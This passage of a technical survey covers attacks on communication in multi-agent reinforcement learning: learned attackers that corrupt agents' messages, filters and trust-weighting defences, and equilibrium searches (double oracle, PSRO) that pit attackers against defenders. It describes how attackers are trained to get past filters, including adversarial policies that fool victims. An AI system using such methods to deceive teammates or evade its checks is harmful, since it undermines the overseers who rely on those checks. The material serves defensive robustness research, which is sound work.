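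Judging each message separately lets one small network serve a team of any size, and the drawback affects only the defender. The guarantee can still hold for a filter without memory, but a filter with memory might have a stronger one.

The defender cannot make up for poor information by studying its own record either. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical records under the same attack, but in at least one of them the team's worst-case return stays too low however many episodes it learns from. In the scouts game, for example, if the defender always trusts A and the attacker always corrupts B, the team gets 10 in every episode. The record looks perfect, but an attacker who switched to A would cut the return to 2.

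### One filter or a team of filters

Xue and colleagues' filter is a single module between senders and receivers that handles every message, and one draw from the mixture determines how it treats them all. Many teams have no such central module, and having one gives attackers a tempting target. If each agent instead runs its own filter and makes its own random draw, the defender is no longer one player, and von Neumann's theorem no longer applies directly.

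Suppose two agents must each trust one of two scouts, and the attacker corrupts one scout. The team gets 1 if both agents trust the honest scout and 0 otherwise. If one coin toss decides for both agents, they both trust the honest scout half the time, so the expected return is 1/2. If each agent tosses its own coin, they both trust the honest scout only a quarter of the time, and biasing the coins cannot guarantee a higher expected return.

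Von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced the *team-maxmin equilibrium* for games of this kind. It gives the best return a team can guarantee when its members agree on their strategies in advance but make their random draws independently. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, worked out how much a team loses by not sharing a draw. In a larger version of the two-scout problem, each teammate and the adversary choose one of m options, and the team gets 1 only if all the choices match. The team can guarantee 1/m with a shared draw, but k teammates can guarantee only 1/mᵏ without one. With three teammates and ten options, the guarantee falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Basilico and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two guarantees is no worse in any other game with the same number of players and options.

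The loss was much smaller on randomly generated games. For two teammates with many options, a shared draw raised the guaranteed return by only about 15% on average. However, cooperative tasks often reward teammates for matching each other more than random games do, so a team of filters may lose more than this average suggests.

A team can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If both agents trust A and the attacker corrupts A, the return is 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to B alone no longer matches its partner and still gets 0. Basilico and colleagues show that a team's worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than its team-maxmin equilibrium, whereas any equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game secures v. Designers who train one filter per agent therefore can't assume that an equilibrium gives a good defence.

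*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that, with enough communication, teammates could coordinate all their actions and get the same value as in the two-player game. But here the attacker is altering the communication. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes a communication device, which lets teammates report what they have seen during play, from a correlation device, which only gives them a joint random recommendation. The agents could get the effect of a correlation device without sending messages if each stored the same list of random numbers before deployment. This works against an attacker on the wireless link, but a hacked team member also has the list and knows every draw in advance. To guard against insiders, the team has to make its draws where members cannot read them, which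 is an argument for a central filter.

The theory of team games also applies to a single filter without memory. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* notes that team equilibria are useful for two-player games in which one player has imperfect recall, meaning it forgets what it saw or did earlier. Such a player resembles a team whose members are the same player at successive steps. If it randomizes separately at each step, it cannot coordinate its choices over time. Drawing one filter at random for the whole episode solves this, but gives the attacker time to work out which filter it is facing.

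### When any agent may be the adversary

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) make each agent its own defender instead of using a separate filter. Their attacker replaces a hacked agent's actions, not its messages, but the honest agents face the same uncertainty about who is malicious. At the start of an episode, each agent has a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversarial, which the other agents cannot see. At most one agent is type 1, and the attacker controls its actions for the whole episode.

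This is a *Bayesian game*, in which players do not know each other's types but assign probabilities to them. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the agents choose the policy that does best on average under their initial probabilities, which they never update. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, each agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities as it watches the others, and acts on the updated ones. Li and colleagues classify earlier robust training methods as ex ante and consider them too conservative, because an agent that treats every teammate as a potential adversary loses much of the benefit of cooperating.

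The difference is clear in one of their tasks, where two agents repeatedly choose between two actions and score by matching or by differing, depending on the state. An agent should coordinate with an honest partner and randomise against an adversarial one, since randomising secures half the points. If it can work out which partner it has, it can play the right policy against each. Otherwise it has to compromise.

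Exact updating would require each agent to know the others' policies, so Li and colleagues train a recurrent network to estimate the probabilities from a running memory of the episode. They prove that an agent that updates does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as one that does not, provided the episode is long enough. The theorem gives no minimum length, and an attacker may do most of its damage early.

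To test the defense, Li and colleagues froze the trained agents, then trained new attackers against each agent in turn. In the matching task, a food-gathering task and a small StarCraft II battle, the defended team came close to the highest possible return under attack. It did about as well as agents that knew the true types, and without an attacker it did about as well as teams given ordinary cooperative training. Averaged over a wider range of disturbances, including random teammates and noisy observations, its return was about 6% higher than the other methods' in the two simpler tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

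The StarCraft battles also show that a hacked agent can mislead others through its movements alone, which a message filter does not check. Against agents that did not update, the hacked unit advanced as if to help. Two damaged units then retreated, and the enemy destroyed a third that they had left exposed. However, the tests excluded some kinds of harm. The rules of the StarCraft task stop a hacked unit from shooting its teammates, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the food-gathering task so that the adversary could not block other agents.

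A message filter could use the same idea and keep a running probability that each sender is malicious. The designer would have to choose the initial probabilities. Li and colleagues gave a probability of one half to an episode with no adversary and divided the rest equally among the agents. This choice affects how much return a team gives up for safety.

### Episodes without an attack

The payoff in the scouts game counts only attacked episodes. With three possible attacks, the equilibrium defender ignores both scouts and gets 5. Now suppose that attacks happen in half of all episodes and the defender cannot tell which. Without an attack, the team gets 10 if the agent trusts A, 8 if it trusts B and 5 if it ignores both. Each entry in the new table is the average of the returns with and without an attack:

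| | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Degrade both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust A** | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| **Trust B** | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Ignore both** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Trusting A now beats ignoring both reports in every column, so the defender never ignores both. If it trusts A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected payoff is 8 − 2p when the attacker corrupts A, 5 + 5p when it corrupts B and 6 + p when it degrades both. The defender maximizes the smallest of these payoffs at p = 2/3, where corrupting A and degrading both each leave it with 20/3. The attacker can hold the defender to this payoff by corrupting A with probability 1/3 and degrading both reports otherwise, so the value of the game is 20/3.

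In attacked episodes, this defender can get as little as 4, compared with 5 from ignoring both scouts. In the other episodes it gets 9.33 instead of 5. If the designer has misjudged how often attacks happen and every episode is attacked, the team can lose up to one point per episode by using this defender.

By the same calculation, the defender should always trust A if attacks happen in fewer than a quarter of episodes, and ignore both scouts if attacks happen in more than 13 out of 16. The 2/3 mixture is best anywhere in between, so a rough estimate of how often attacks happen is good enough in this game.

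Giving the attacker the option of not attacking would not help. An attacker who wants the team's return to be low never gains by holding back, so the value would stay at 5. The quiet episodes have to come from something outside the attacker's control, such as the time it takes to hack an agent. Estimating the probability of a quiet episode from past attacks is riskier, because an attacker who learns that the team expects quiet half the time can attack more often.

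### Attackers with other aims

Everything so far assumes that the attacker wants only a low team return. Real attackers may also want to avoid detection, save effort or pursue a goal of their own. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's motive. Liu and colleagues note that an equilibrium is more than the defender needs, since it also requires the attacker to play well.

The defender gives up return by preparing for the worst attack if the attacker's aims would have ruled that attack out. Suppose that degrading both reports is conspicuous, and the attacker subtracts 2 points from its payoff for the risk of getting caught. The game is then no longer zero-sum. But if the penalty depends only on what the attacker does, adding it to the defender's payoff makes the two payoffs sum to zero again. This does not change which defence is best against any given attack, because the defender has no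 influence on the penalty. The usual method then works on the return plus the penalty.

In the scouts game with an attack in every episode, this raises the "degrade both" column from 4, 4 and 5 to 6, 6 and 7. The attacker no longer uses it, so the defender can go back to trusting A with probability 3/7 and B otherwise, for a return of 5.43. A defender that assumes the attacker's payoff is the negative of its own ignores both scouts and gets only 5.

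That caution lowers the payoff by 0.43 points, but dropping it is risky. If the attacker does not mind getting caught, it degrades both reports, and the 3/7 mixture gets 4. Trusting the scouts gives a higher average payoff only if the designer is more than 70% sure that the attacker will hold back.

Often the risk of detection also depends on the filter, which flags some lies and lets others through. The defender then influences the penalty for lying, so the trick fails. Games of this kind can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and playing a strategy from one of them does not guarantee a player that equilibrium's payoff.

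The zero-sum defender can look far too cautious when the attacker has its own goal. Suppose an attacker who hacks the scouts profits only when the agent follows a false report from B. This attacker always corrupts B, so a defender that knew the motive could trust A and get 10, about twice what either equilibrium defender gets. But if the designer guesses the motive wrong and the attacker corrupts A, a defender that trusts A gets the team 2.

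An attacker that tries to stay hidden does not necessarily do less harm. In simulated sumo matches between robots, Liu and colleagues trained attackers that were much less conspicuous than unrestricted ones and won just as often.

Xue and colleagues' model has a small mismatch between the game and the training. In the game, the attacker's payoff is exactly the negative of the team return, but training also penalizes the attacker for straying from the honest message. The penalty's weight is only 0.001, so it may hardly matter. If it does have an effect, the attacker holds back and the defender looks safer than it is. A designer who wants to model a stealthy attacker can limit the messages it can send, or add a penalty for detection to the payoff and use that same payoff to train both players and to solve the game.

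## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Once the designer has defined the players, their information and the payoff, the basic operation in searching for an equilibrium is computing a best response, either for the attacker against a fixed message filter or for the filter against a fixed attacker. Reinforcement learning can approximate both.

### Why one side has to stay frozen

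Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the agent's action and chance, under fixed rules. A game breaks this assumption because the outcome also depends on an opponent who may change. Freezing the opponent's policy turns the game into a Markov decision process for the agent that is still learning. For example, if a filter at the traffic junction flags 70% of messages from the north and never learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment's randomness, like the arrival of cars.

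In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction to attack simulated robots. With the victim's policy fixed, its choices become part of the transition probabilities and the reward, and the attacker faces a single-player problem. They argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. An attacker playing the blocker won 86% of episodes, while an ordinary opponent won 47%. The attacker never stood up, and instead lay on the ground in positions that confused the runner's network. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims had, so finding a weakness can take much less training than creating the system that has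 it.

The reduction fails if both sides learn at once. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes that other agents can correctly be treated as part of the environment if they are frozen, but not if every agent is changing during training. For example, if the attacker switches to the east while the filter is learning to distrust messages from the north, the filter's experience no longer matches what the attacker does.

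An older remedy is to train the two in turns. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) freezes the agent and trains an adversary that distorts its observations, then freezes the adversary and trains the agent, and repeats. Each turn is a well-defined learning problem, but the agent only trains against the current adversary and, as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes, may adapt to that specific type of attacker. An equilibrium search keeps the earlier opponents and trains against a mixture of them. Training against the mixture is still a single-player problem, because the opponent drawn at the start of the episode is another hidden fact about the world, like the route of a car that is not yet in view.

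### Proximal policy optimisation

Xue and colleagues train both players with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The current policy plays a batch of episodes. For each decision, the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than expected in that situation. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected outcome. Training then makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

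It would be wasteful to use each batch for only one small update. But the batch describes how the old policy behaved, and after many updates the new policy may be so different that the data no longer apply. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each decision, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

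Suppose a filter flagged a message with probability 0.4 and this turned out well, with an advantage of 2. If updates raise the probability to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the unclipped term is 3. With ε = 0.2, the ratio is clipped at 1.2, which caps the term at 2.4, so this batch gives no incentive to raise the probability above 0.48. The cap applies only to improvements. If an update makes a bad decision more likely, the formula includes the full penalty, and later updates can correct the mistake.

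Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, because one task went very badly. Xue and colleagues set ε to 0.5, looser than any value Schulman's team tried, and don't say whether a tighter limit would have produced stronger attackers or filters.

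### What the attacker trains on

The attacker's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the alteration to the honest message is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the team's reward, so an alteration has a positive advantage when the team does worse than expected. The penalty for changing the honest message is 0.001 times the squared distance between that message and the one the agent sends.

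The spread of the normal distribution stays fixed during training, so the attacker can't learn to be precise. Randomness helps it explore early on, but against a frozen filter some attack without randomness is always at least as good. If the most harmful lie is an exact copy of what an honest agent would send in another situation, the attacker can only send a noisy version of it, which may be easier for the filter to flag.

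### What the filter trains on

Xue and colleagues jointly train the filter's two parts, the detector that flags messages and the reconstructor that rewrites them, on an objective with three terms.

The first is the PPO term, which trains the detector's decisions on the team's reward. Learning from this term alone is slow, because a detector that starts by flagging messages at random seldom finds a combination of flags that improves the return. The second term therefore rewards the detector slightly for assigning high probability to the correct label, which is available only in training, when the simulator records which messages the attacker altered. The third term penalises the squared distance between the reconstructor's output and the honest message. Its training data include honest messages, which the reconstructor should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little damage. The second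 and third terms each have a weight of 0.001.

The third term is the only one that trains the reconstructor, since the other two depend only on the detector's network. Its small weight doesn't slow the reconstructor's learning much, because the optimiser, Adam, scales its steps to the typical size of the gradients. So the reconstructor learns to restore honest messages, but its training doesn't account for which mistakes hurt the team most.

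Suppose a car's honest message is +1 when the road is clear and −1 when another car is coming, each half the time. If the attacker replaces both with the same false value, the reconstructor cannot tell which message the car meant to send. Its average squared error is 1 if it always outputs 0 and 2 if it always outputs +1 or always outputs −1, so it learns to output 0. The receiving car's network may never have received a 0 in training, so its behavior could be unpredictable. A reconstructor trained on the team return would output −1, because braking unnecessarily lowers the return by a few hundredths of a point and a collision lowers it by 10.

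### Neither side trains on exactly the stated payoff

The distance penalty makes the attacker's training objective slightly different from the game's payoff, and the two auxiliary terms do the same to the filter's objective.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that adding to the players' rewards leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if each player's extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, s is the current state, s′ is the next one and γ is the discount factor. When the extra rewards of an episode are added up with discounting, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only a term for the starting state, which no player can influence. Extra rewards of any other form change the equilibria in some games. The distance penalty depends on the message the attacker sends, and no later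 term cancels it. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because Xue's team put the penalty in the training objective rather than the reward, but the penalty still pulls the attacker away from the most harmful message.

The penalty grows with the size of the lie. If the squared distance is summed over a message of fifty numbers, changing each number by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.0125 points, while changing each by 10 incurs 5 points, half the penalty for a collision. The penalty is therefore negligible for subtle lies but substantial for the extreme messages an attacker uses to overcome a large team that averages the messages it receives.

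The detector's auxiliary terms look less worrying. If the detector assigns an altered message only a 10% chance of being malicious, the penalty is about 0.002 points, which matters only where the team return gives no guidance.

When Xue's team solve the game between a set of attackers and a set of filters, they score each pairing by the average team return, which is the correct payoff. The extra terms still affect which policies enter those sets. If the penalty discourages an attack, that attack never enters the attackers' set, and the defender never trains against it. A designer could keep the extra terms while a policy learns the basics and reduce them to zero before the end of each training run.

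### Attack, repair and renewed attack

Xue and colleagues tested three systems in which agents learn to communicate. They tested CommNet, in which agents average each other's messages, on the hunting game. A catch requires at least two of the three predators and earns 10 points, and in one version of the game a failed attempt loses half a point. They tested TarMAC on driving cars through junctions, and NDQ, which trains agents to send short messages that carry as much useful information as possible, on small battles in StarCraft II.

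In each experiment, the researchers first trained an attack policy for one member of the frozen team. They then froze the attacker and trained the filter, and finally froze the filter and trained the attacker again. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

The first attack cut CommNet's return by 40% without a penalty for failed catches and by 33% with one. A message attack could do more damage than this, because the researchers stopped training the attacker when the return reached a preset threshold (23 points without the penalty, 20 with it). With the filter in place, the return rose back towards its level before the attack.

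TarMAC's success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Task | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (one junction, up to 5 cars) | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard (four junctions, up to 20 cars) | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

On the easy task, the filter recovered nearly three quarters of the success lost to the attack. But the cars still failed in about 36 of every thousand episodes with the attack and the filter, compared with one in a thousand without an attack. On the hard task, the intervals are too wide to show whether the filter helped.

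NDQ's win rate fell sharply under attack, and the filter brought it back to around 60% on one map and 55% on the other. On the first map, three exploding units must attack together to kill their target, so one confused unit loses the battle. Xue's team examined one moment in such a battle and found that the false message changed which action an honest unit rated best, and the repaired message changed it back.

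An attacker retrained against the frozen filter cut CommNet's return by about 30% in the first version of the hunting game and 20% in the second, and NDQ's win rate fell again. CommNet's losses were smaller than the 40% and 33% it suffered without a defence, even though the researchers had stopped training the first attacker early. The filter thus seems to have kept some of its value against an attacker trained to get round it, although longer training might have removed the rest.

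Gleave and colleagues found the same pattern with their robots. Retraining a victim against one attacker protected it from that attacker, but a new round of attack training found another that beat it. Encouragingly, the new attacker won by physically getting in the way, which is closer to how the game is supposed to work, and the researchers suggest that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attackers.

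Xue's team also tested whether the filter needs both of its parts. When they replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, the agents hardly recovered. They then restored the reconstructor and replaced the detector with a random choice of which agent's message to rewrite, and the defence again did poorly. They ran both tests on one task for each of the three systems.

Both replacements are fairly weak comparisons. A random message may be worse than no message, so the first test shows that a filter needs a sensible substitute for a flagged message, perhaps just the average of the other messages. In a team of three, choosing an agent at random finds the malicious one only a third of the time. A harder test of the detector would have been to rewrite every message, since the reconstructor learns to leave honest messages unchanged. If that worked nearly as well, the team could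 do without a detector, and the attacker would have one fewer network to fool.

### Other defenders that could play the same role

The equilibrium search works with any defence, not just this filter, as long as the designer can train the defence against a frozen attacker and measure the team return.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, object to rewriting messages. A useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, so if an attacker has replaced it, the receiver may be unable to recover the original. Their method, ADMAC, lets each agent decide how much to trust each message, based on its own observations and its memory of the episode. For example, an agent that has already searched a location can tell that a message placing the target there is false, which Xue's filter could not do because it processes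 one message at a time.

ADMAC turns an agent's own observations into a score for each action. Each message adds its own scores, multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, and the totals determine the probability of each action. Suppose a car's observations give gas a score of 1 and brake a score of 0, an honest message adds 3 to brake, and a false one adds 3 to gas. With full weight on both messages, the totals are 4 for gas and 3 for brake, and the car picks gas with probability 73%. If the false message gets a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.3 and 3, and the probability falls to 15%. Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always makes the action it most recommends more likely. They don't prove a limit on the size of a message's scores, so a small weight helps only if the network keeps those scores moderate.

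To train the reliability estimator, they replaced some of the messages in about 300,000 samples and labelled each message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have taken without any tampering. Under this rule, an altered message can be reliable and an unaltered one unreliable. These labels are closer to the team's goal than Xue's, which record only whether the attacker altered the message.

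In three search and collection tasks with five agents, ADMAC had the best overall results under four kinds of attack, none of them identical to those in its training data. It was compared with a TarMAC team without a defence, an agent trained on attacks in the usual way, and the voting method of Sun and colleagues. Voting did badly even without an attack, because the consensus overrides information that only one agent has. Yu's team acknowledge a related weakness in ADMAC: when a message carries information nobody else has, the receiver has little to check it against. A version of ADMAC with a perfect reliability estimator did better still. None of the four attacks learned from experience over many episodes, so these tests give little evidence of how ADMAC would fare against an attacker that trained against it. The equilibrium search would train such an attacker.

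Ma and colleagues retrain the team instead of adding a filter. In their method, DMAC, the team learns to communicate while the adversary blocks the channels it relies on most, which spreads the traffic more evenly. In a StarCraft battle with nine agents, the standard deviation of how often each channel was used fell from 14.0 to 9.0, with about the same total traffic. The win rates there, for a communication system called T2MAC, were:

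| Defence | No attack | Learned attack | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| Message filter (Xue) | 80.9% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| Voting (Sun) | 82.2% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 69.9% |

Both attacks changed the content of messages, whereas the adversary in training could only block them, so in this case training against one kind of disturbance also helped against another. DMAC also performed better on three other tasks and with a second communication system. However, DMAC's developers ran the comparison themselves and reported no error ranges. They also describe Xue's defence only as a two-stage filter and don't mention the equilibrium search.

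DMAC's advantage probably comes from retraining the team, which gives it the fallback that a frozen team lacks. But computing each best response for the defender would then require retraining the whole communication policy.

DMAC's adversary would also need a different objective to fit the zero-sum game. It maximises roughly 1 / (team reward + number of blocked channels), so it can prefer an attack that does less harm on average. Ignoring blocked channels, an attack that always holds the team to 5 points earns the adversary 1/5 = 0.2. An attack that leaves the team with 1 point half the time and 19 points otherwise earns 0.53 on average, although the team averages 10 points. Using the negative of the team return as the objective would remove the problem.

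*BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for suspicious agents in a network of traffic lights, using features from whole runs rather than single messages. A low reward at one junction is weak evidence against the agent there, because the congestion may have spread from elsewhere. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the messages as long, structured vectors that a receiver can still decode after some distortion. This should help against noise on the link, but a hacked sender could presumably encode false information in the same format.

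### Weak attackers flatter a defence

With all these training schemes, a filter that has faced only weak attackers looks good, and its designer may not realise that the attackers were weak. Standen and colleagues show how easily this can happen. In teams without any defence, they altered the messages that one agent received and varied how the attack chose its timing, messages and aim.

On a traffic task with four junctions and up to 20 cars, the team return was −28.2 without an attack. One attack struck in about a quarter of all steps and changed the affected car's action every time, but the return was still −29.1. Another attack struck about equally often and lowered the return to −169.8, with between 13 and 14 collisions per episode instead of 0.14. Ranking these attacks by how often they changed an agent's action would have wrongly made the first look stronger.

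Much of the difference seems to be timing. When the researchers kept their own method for choosing moments and varied only its aim, an attack that tried to make the car do something other than what it had planned left returns of around −31. Two aims that took account of how bad the new action would be left returns between −152 and −228. The cars in this task can only go or stop, so every aim pushes a car towards the same unplanned action, but the aim also determines when the attack strikes and which car it targets. The first aim picks moments when a car is easy to sway, which tend to be those when both actions are about equally good. The other aims favour moments when a mistake would do a lot of harm. The choice of which messages to alter mattered much less on this task, despite the study's title. Picking the most influential messages instead of random ones changed the return by only a few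 points in most cases.

If a designer tested a filter against the weak attack, the return would be about −30 with or without the filter, so the filter would seem to withstand the attack. Training would go wrong in the same way, because the filter learns from the difference that flagging a message makes to the return. Here it makes almost none, so the filter would learn only from the labels. Standen's team tested no defences, so this is an inference from their results, but it follows directly from how the filter learns.

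An attacker that trains on the team return, as Xue's does, can learn when to lie on its own, because its advantage estimates are large at the moments when a lie does harm. This is a good reason to use reinforcement learning, which Standen's team avoided because of the resources it needs. But reinforcement learning doesn't make the attacker optimal. In the DMAC experiments on the traffic task, the undefended T2MAC team had a success rate of 43.6% under random messages and 45.8% under the learned attack. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a true best response would do at least as much harm as random messages.

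A system can also look safe because the attacker is limited. Standen's team tested agents that choose from four messages, and most attacks barely affected them. But the attacks could move a message by a distance of at most 1, and valid messages are at least 2 apart, so they could not turn one valid message into another, as a hacked sender would. The researchers note that a receiver could defend against small changes by rounding each message to the nearest valid one, and that attackers would then have to replace messages outright.

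No single attack was best throughout. On the same four-junction task, with attacks in about three quarters of the steps, a simpler method that attacked when the car rated its actions very differently brought the return down to −261, while Standen's methods brought it down to −178 and −190. A designer should therefore train several attackers with different starting points, and perhaps different methods, and keep the most harmful one. Gleave and colleagues did this with five seeds for each victim. Averaging over seeds, as researchers usually do when reporting results, is wrong here because the defender's guarantee concerns the worst attacker.

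Training against a stronger attacker also seems to produce a better defender. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compared an agent trained against a weaker adversary with one trained against a stronger adversary. Each did better against the kind of adversary it had trained with, but the first agent lost far more when it faced the stronger adversary than the second lost when it faced the weaker one.

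## Running the search for an equilibrium

If the attacker and the defender train in turns, each against the other's latest policy, the scouts game never settles.

### Why taking turns goes round in circles

The defender first trusts scout A. The attacker's best response is to corrupt A, which reduces the team's return to 2. The defender then learns to trust B, and the return rises to 8. The attacker switches to corrupting B, and the return falls to 2 again. The defender goes back to trusting A and gets 10, the attacker corrupts A, and the cycle repeats.

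The defender's worst-case return stays at 2 throughout, though the designer may see progress because the return jumps to 8 or 10 each time the defender trains. The defender never learns to ignore both scouts, which would guarantee a return of 5, because ignoring both is never the best response to an attacker who always corrupts the same scout. For a similar reason, the attacker never learns to degrade both reports.

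Neural networks may not cycle so neatly, since a retrained filter may keep some of its old abilities, but the procedure doesn't reward it for doing so. The usual remedy is to keep every policy and train against a mixture of them.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary chooses where to hide sensors. Their *double oracle algorithm* needs an oracle for each player, meaning any procedure that computes a best response to a fixed opponent. It works on a *restricted game*, a small game between only the policies found so far:

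1. Start with one arbitrary policy for each player.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, for example by linear programming. This gives a mixture for each player.
3. Compute each player's best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all the policies in the full game.
4. Add the best responses to the restricted game and return to step 2. Stop if neither of them is new.

Step 3 also bounds the value v of the full game. The lower bound W is the defender's worst-case return, and the upper bound B is the most that any defender could get against the attacker's mixture. The designer can therefore also stop once B − W is small enough.

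Starting from "trust A" and "corrupt B", the algorithm solves the scouts game in five rounds:

| Round | Defences | Attacks | Value of the restricted game | W | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust A | Corrupt B | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | Trust A | Corrupt A or B | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Trust A or B | Corrupt A or B | 5.43 | 4 | 5.43 |
| 4 | Trust A or B | All three | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | All three | All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

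In round 1, the defender already has the best response to "corrupt B". The attacker's best response to "trust A" is to corrupt A, so the algorithm adds that attack. In round 2, the defender can still only trust A, so the attacker corrupts A every time and the value drops to 2. The defender's best response is to trust B.

Round 3 is the game with two attacks, so the defender trusts A with probability 3/7. The attacker can still lower the return to 4 by degrading both reports, and in round 4 it does so in every episode. The defender then gets 4 whichever scout it trusts, so its best response is to ignore both. In round 5, neither player can gain from a new policy, so the search ends.

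Alternating training did not find this solution because the two missing policies depend on each other. The defender gains from ignoring both scouts only if the attacker degrades both reports often enough, and the attacker gains from degrading both only if the defender mixes policies.

The value of a restricted game is what the defender can secure against the attacks found so far. A designer who stopped in round 3 would see a value of 5.43 in the table, although the defender's real guarantee was 4. Missing defences can make the value too low. In round 4 the value is 4, but a defender that ignored both scouts would be sure of 5. The value can therefore rise and fall during the search, and a high value may only mean that the search has not yet found the worst attack. W is never above the restricted game's value, because the full game includes every attack in the restricted game.

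The search in the scouts game added all six policies, so solving the full table directly would have been quicker. In larger games, the search can save time. McMahan's team divided a map of a university building into grids and gave the adversary between 16 and 328 possible sensor placements. The algorithm finished in 14 to 47 rounds despite the enormous number of possible paths. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, it took 18 seconds, while solving the whole game as one linear program took nearly two and a half hours, partly because the solver ran low on memory.

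If the list of possible attacks is short, the designer can put them all in the table at the start and search only for defences. McMahan and colleagues call this the single oracle algorithm. In the scouts game, starting from "trust A", the search takes three rounds, with values of 2, 4 and 5. Each value is a true guarantee because the table includes every attack.

### From exact tables to neural networks

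For message attacks, no one can compute exact best responses or write down the payoffs. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalises the double oracle algorithm to such games with *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to approximate best responses and simulation to estimate the payoff table, and it lets the designer choose which mixture of opponents to train against.

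With message filters, a PSRO search might go as follows:

1. **Initial policies.** Lanctot's team started each player with a policy that acts at random. For messages, a sensible start is a filter that changes nothing and an attacker that alters nothing. The first entry in the table is then the team's ordinary return.
2. **Payoff table.** The designer runs many episodes of each filter against each attacker and records the average team return.
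3. **Restricted game.** A linear program finds the equilibrium of this table.
4. **Best responses.** The designer trains a new attacker. At the start of each training episode, the program draws one filter from the defender's mixture, and the attacker does not learn which one it is facing. The designer trains a new filter against draws from the attacker's mixture in the same way.
5. **Larger table.** With m filters and n attackers in the old table, the two new policies add m + n + 1 entries to simulate. The search then returns to step 3 or stops.

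Step 4 is the slow part of the early rounds. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a network trained from scratch in every round may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour. Starting from a copy of an earlier network saves time but probably makes the new attacker more likely to find a variation on an old lie than a new kind of attack.

### Which opponents to train against

Alternating training is PSRO with all the weight on the opponent's latest policy. Putting equal weight on all the opponent's policies gives *fictitious play*, an older method for solving games.

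In the scouts game, a search that weights policies equally and discards repeats would stop early, with a worst-case return of 2. After round 1, the attacker's policies are "corrupt B" and "corrupt A". Against an even mixture of these, the defender does best to keep trusting A, which averages 6, while trusting B averages 5. The attacker's best response to "trust A" is "corrupt A", which it already has, so the search would add nothing new. Fictitious play keeps the repeated policy. With two copies of "corrupt A" and one of "corrupt B", trusting B averages 6 and trusting A only 4.67, so the defender switches to trusting B and the search continues. Fictitious play shifts the weights gradually, whereas an equilibrium solver adjusts them at once.

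Training against the equilibrium mixture also has a drawback, because policies with no weight in the mixture never appear in training. In round 2 of the scouts search, the attacker always corrupts A, so a filter trained against this mixture would receive no false messages from B, even though the search has already found that attack. Lanctot's team therefore used a smoothed mixture, in which each of the K + 1 policies has a probability of at least γ/(K + 1). With ten policies and γ = 0.1, every policy appears in at least 1% of episodes.

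It is unclear whether smoothing helps in general. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mixtures on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. The comparison measured how much an opponent could win on average against the best mixture of the policies found, so lower is better. With 13 cards and the same total training, the equilibrium mixture reached 0.19, equal weights 0.23 and Lanctot's smoothed mixture 0.37. A designer could try equilibrium and smoothed mixtures for the first few rounds and continue with whichever turns up more harmful attacks.

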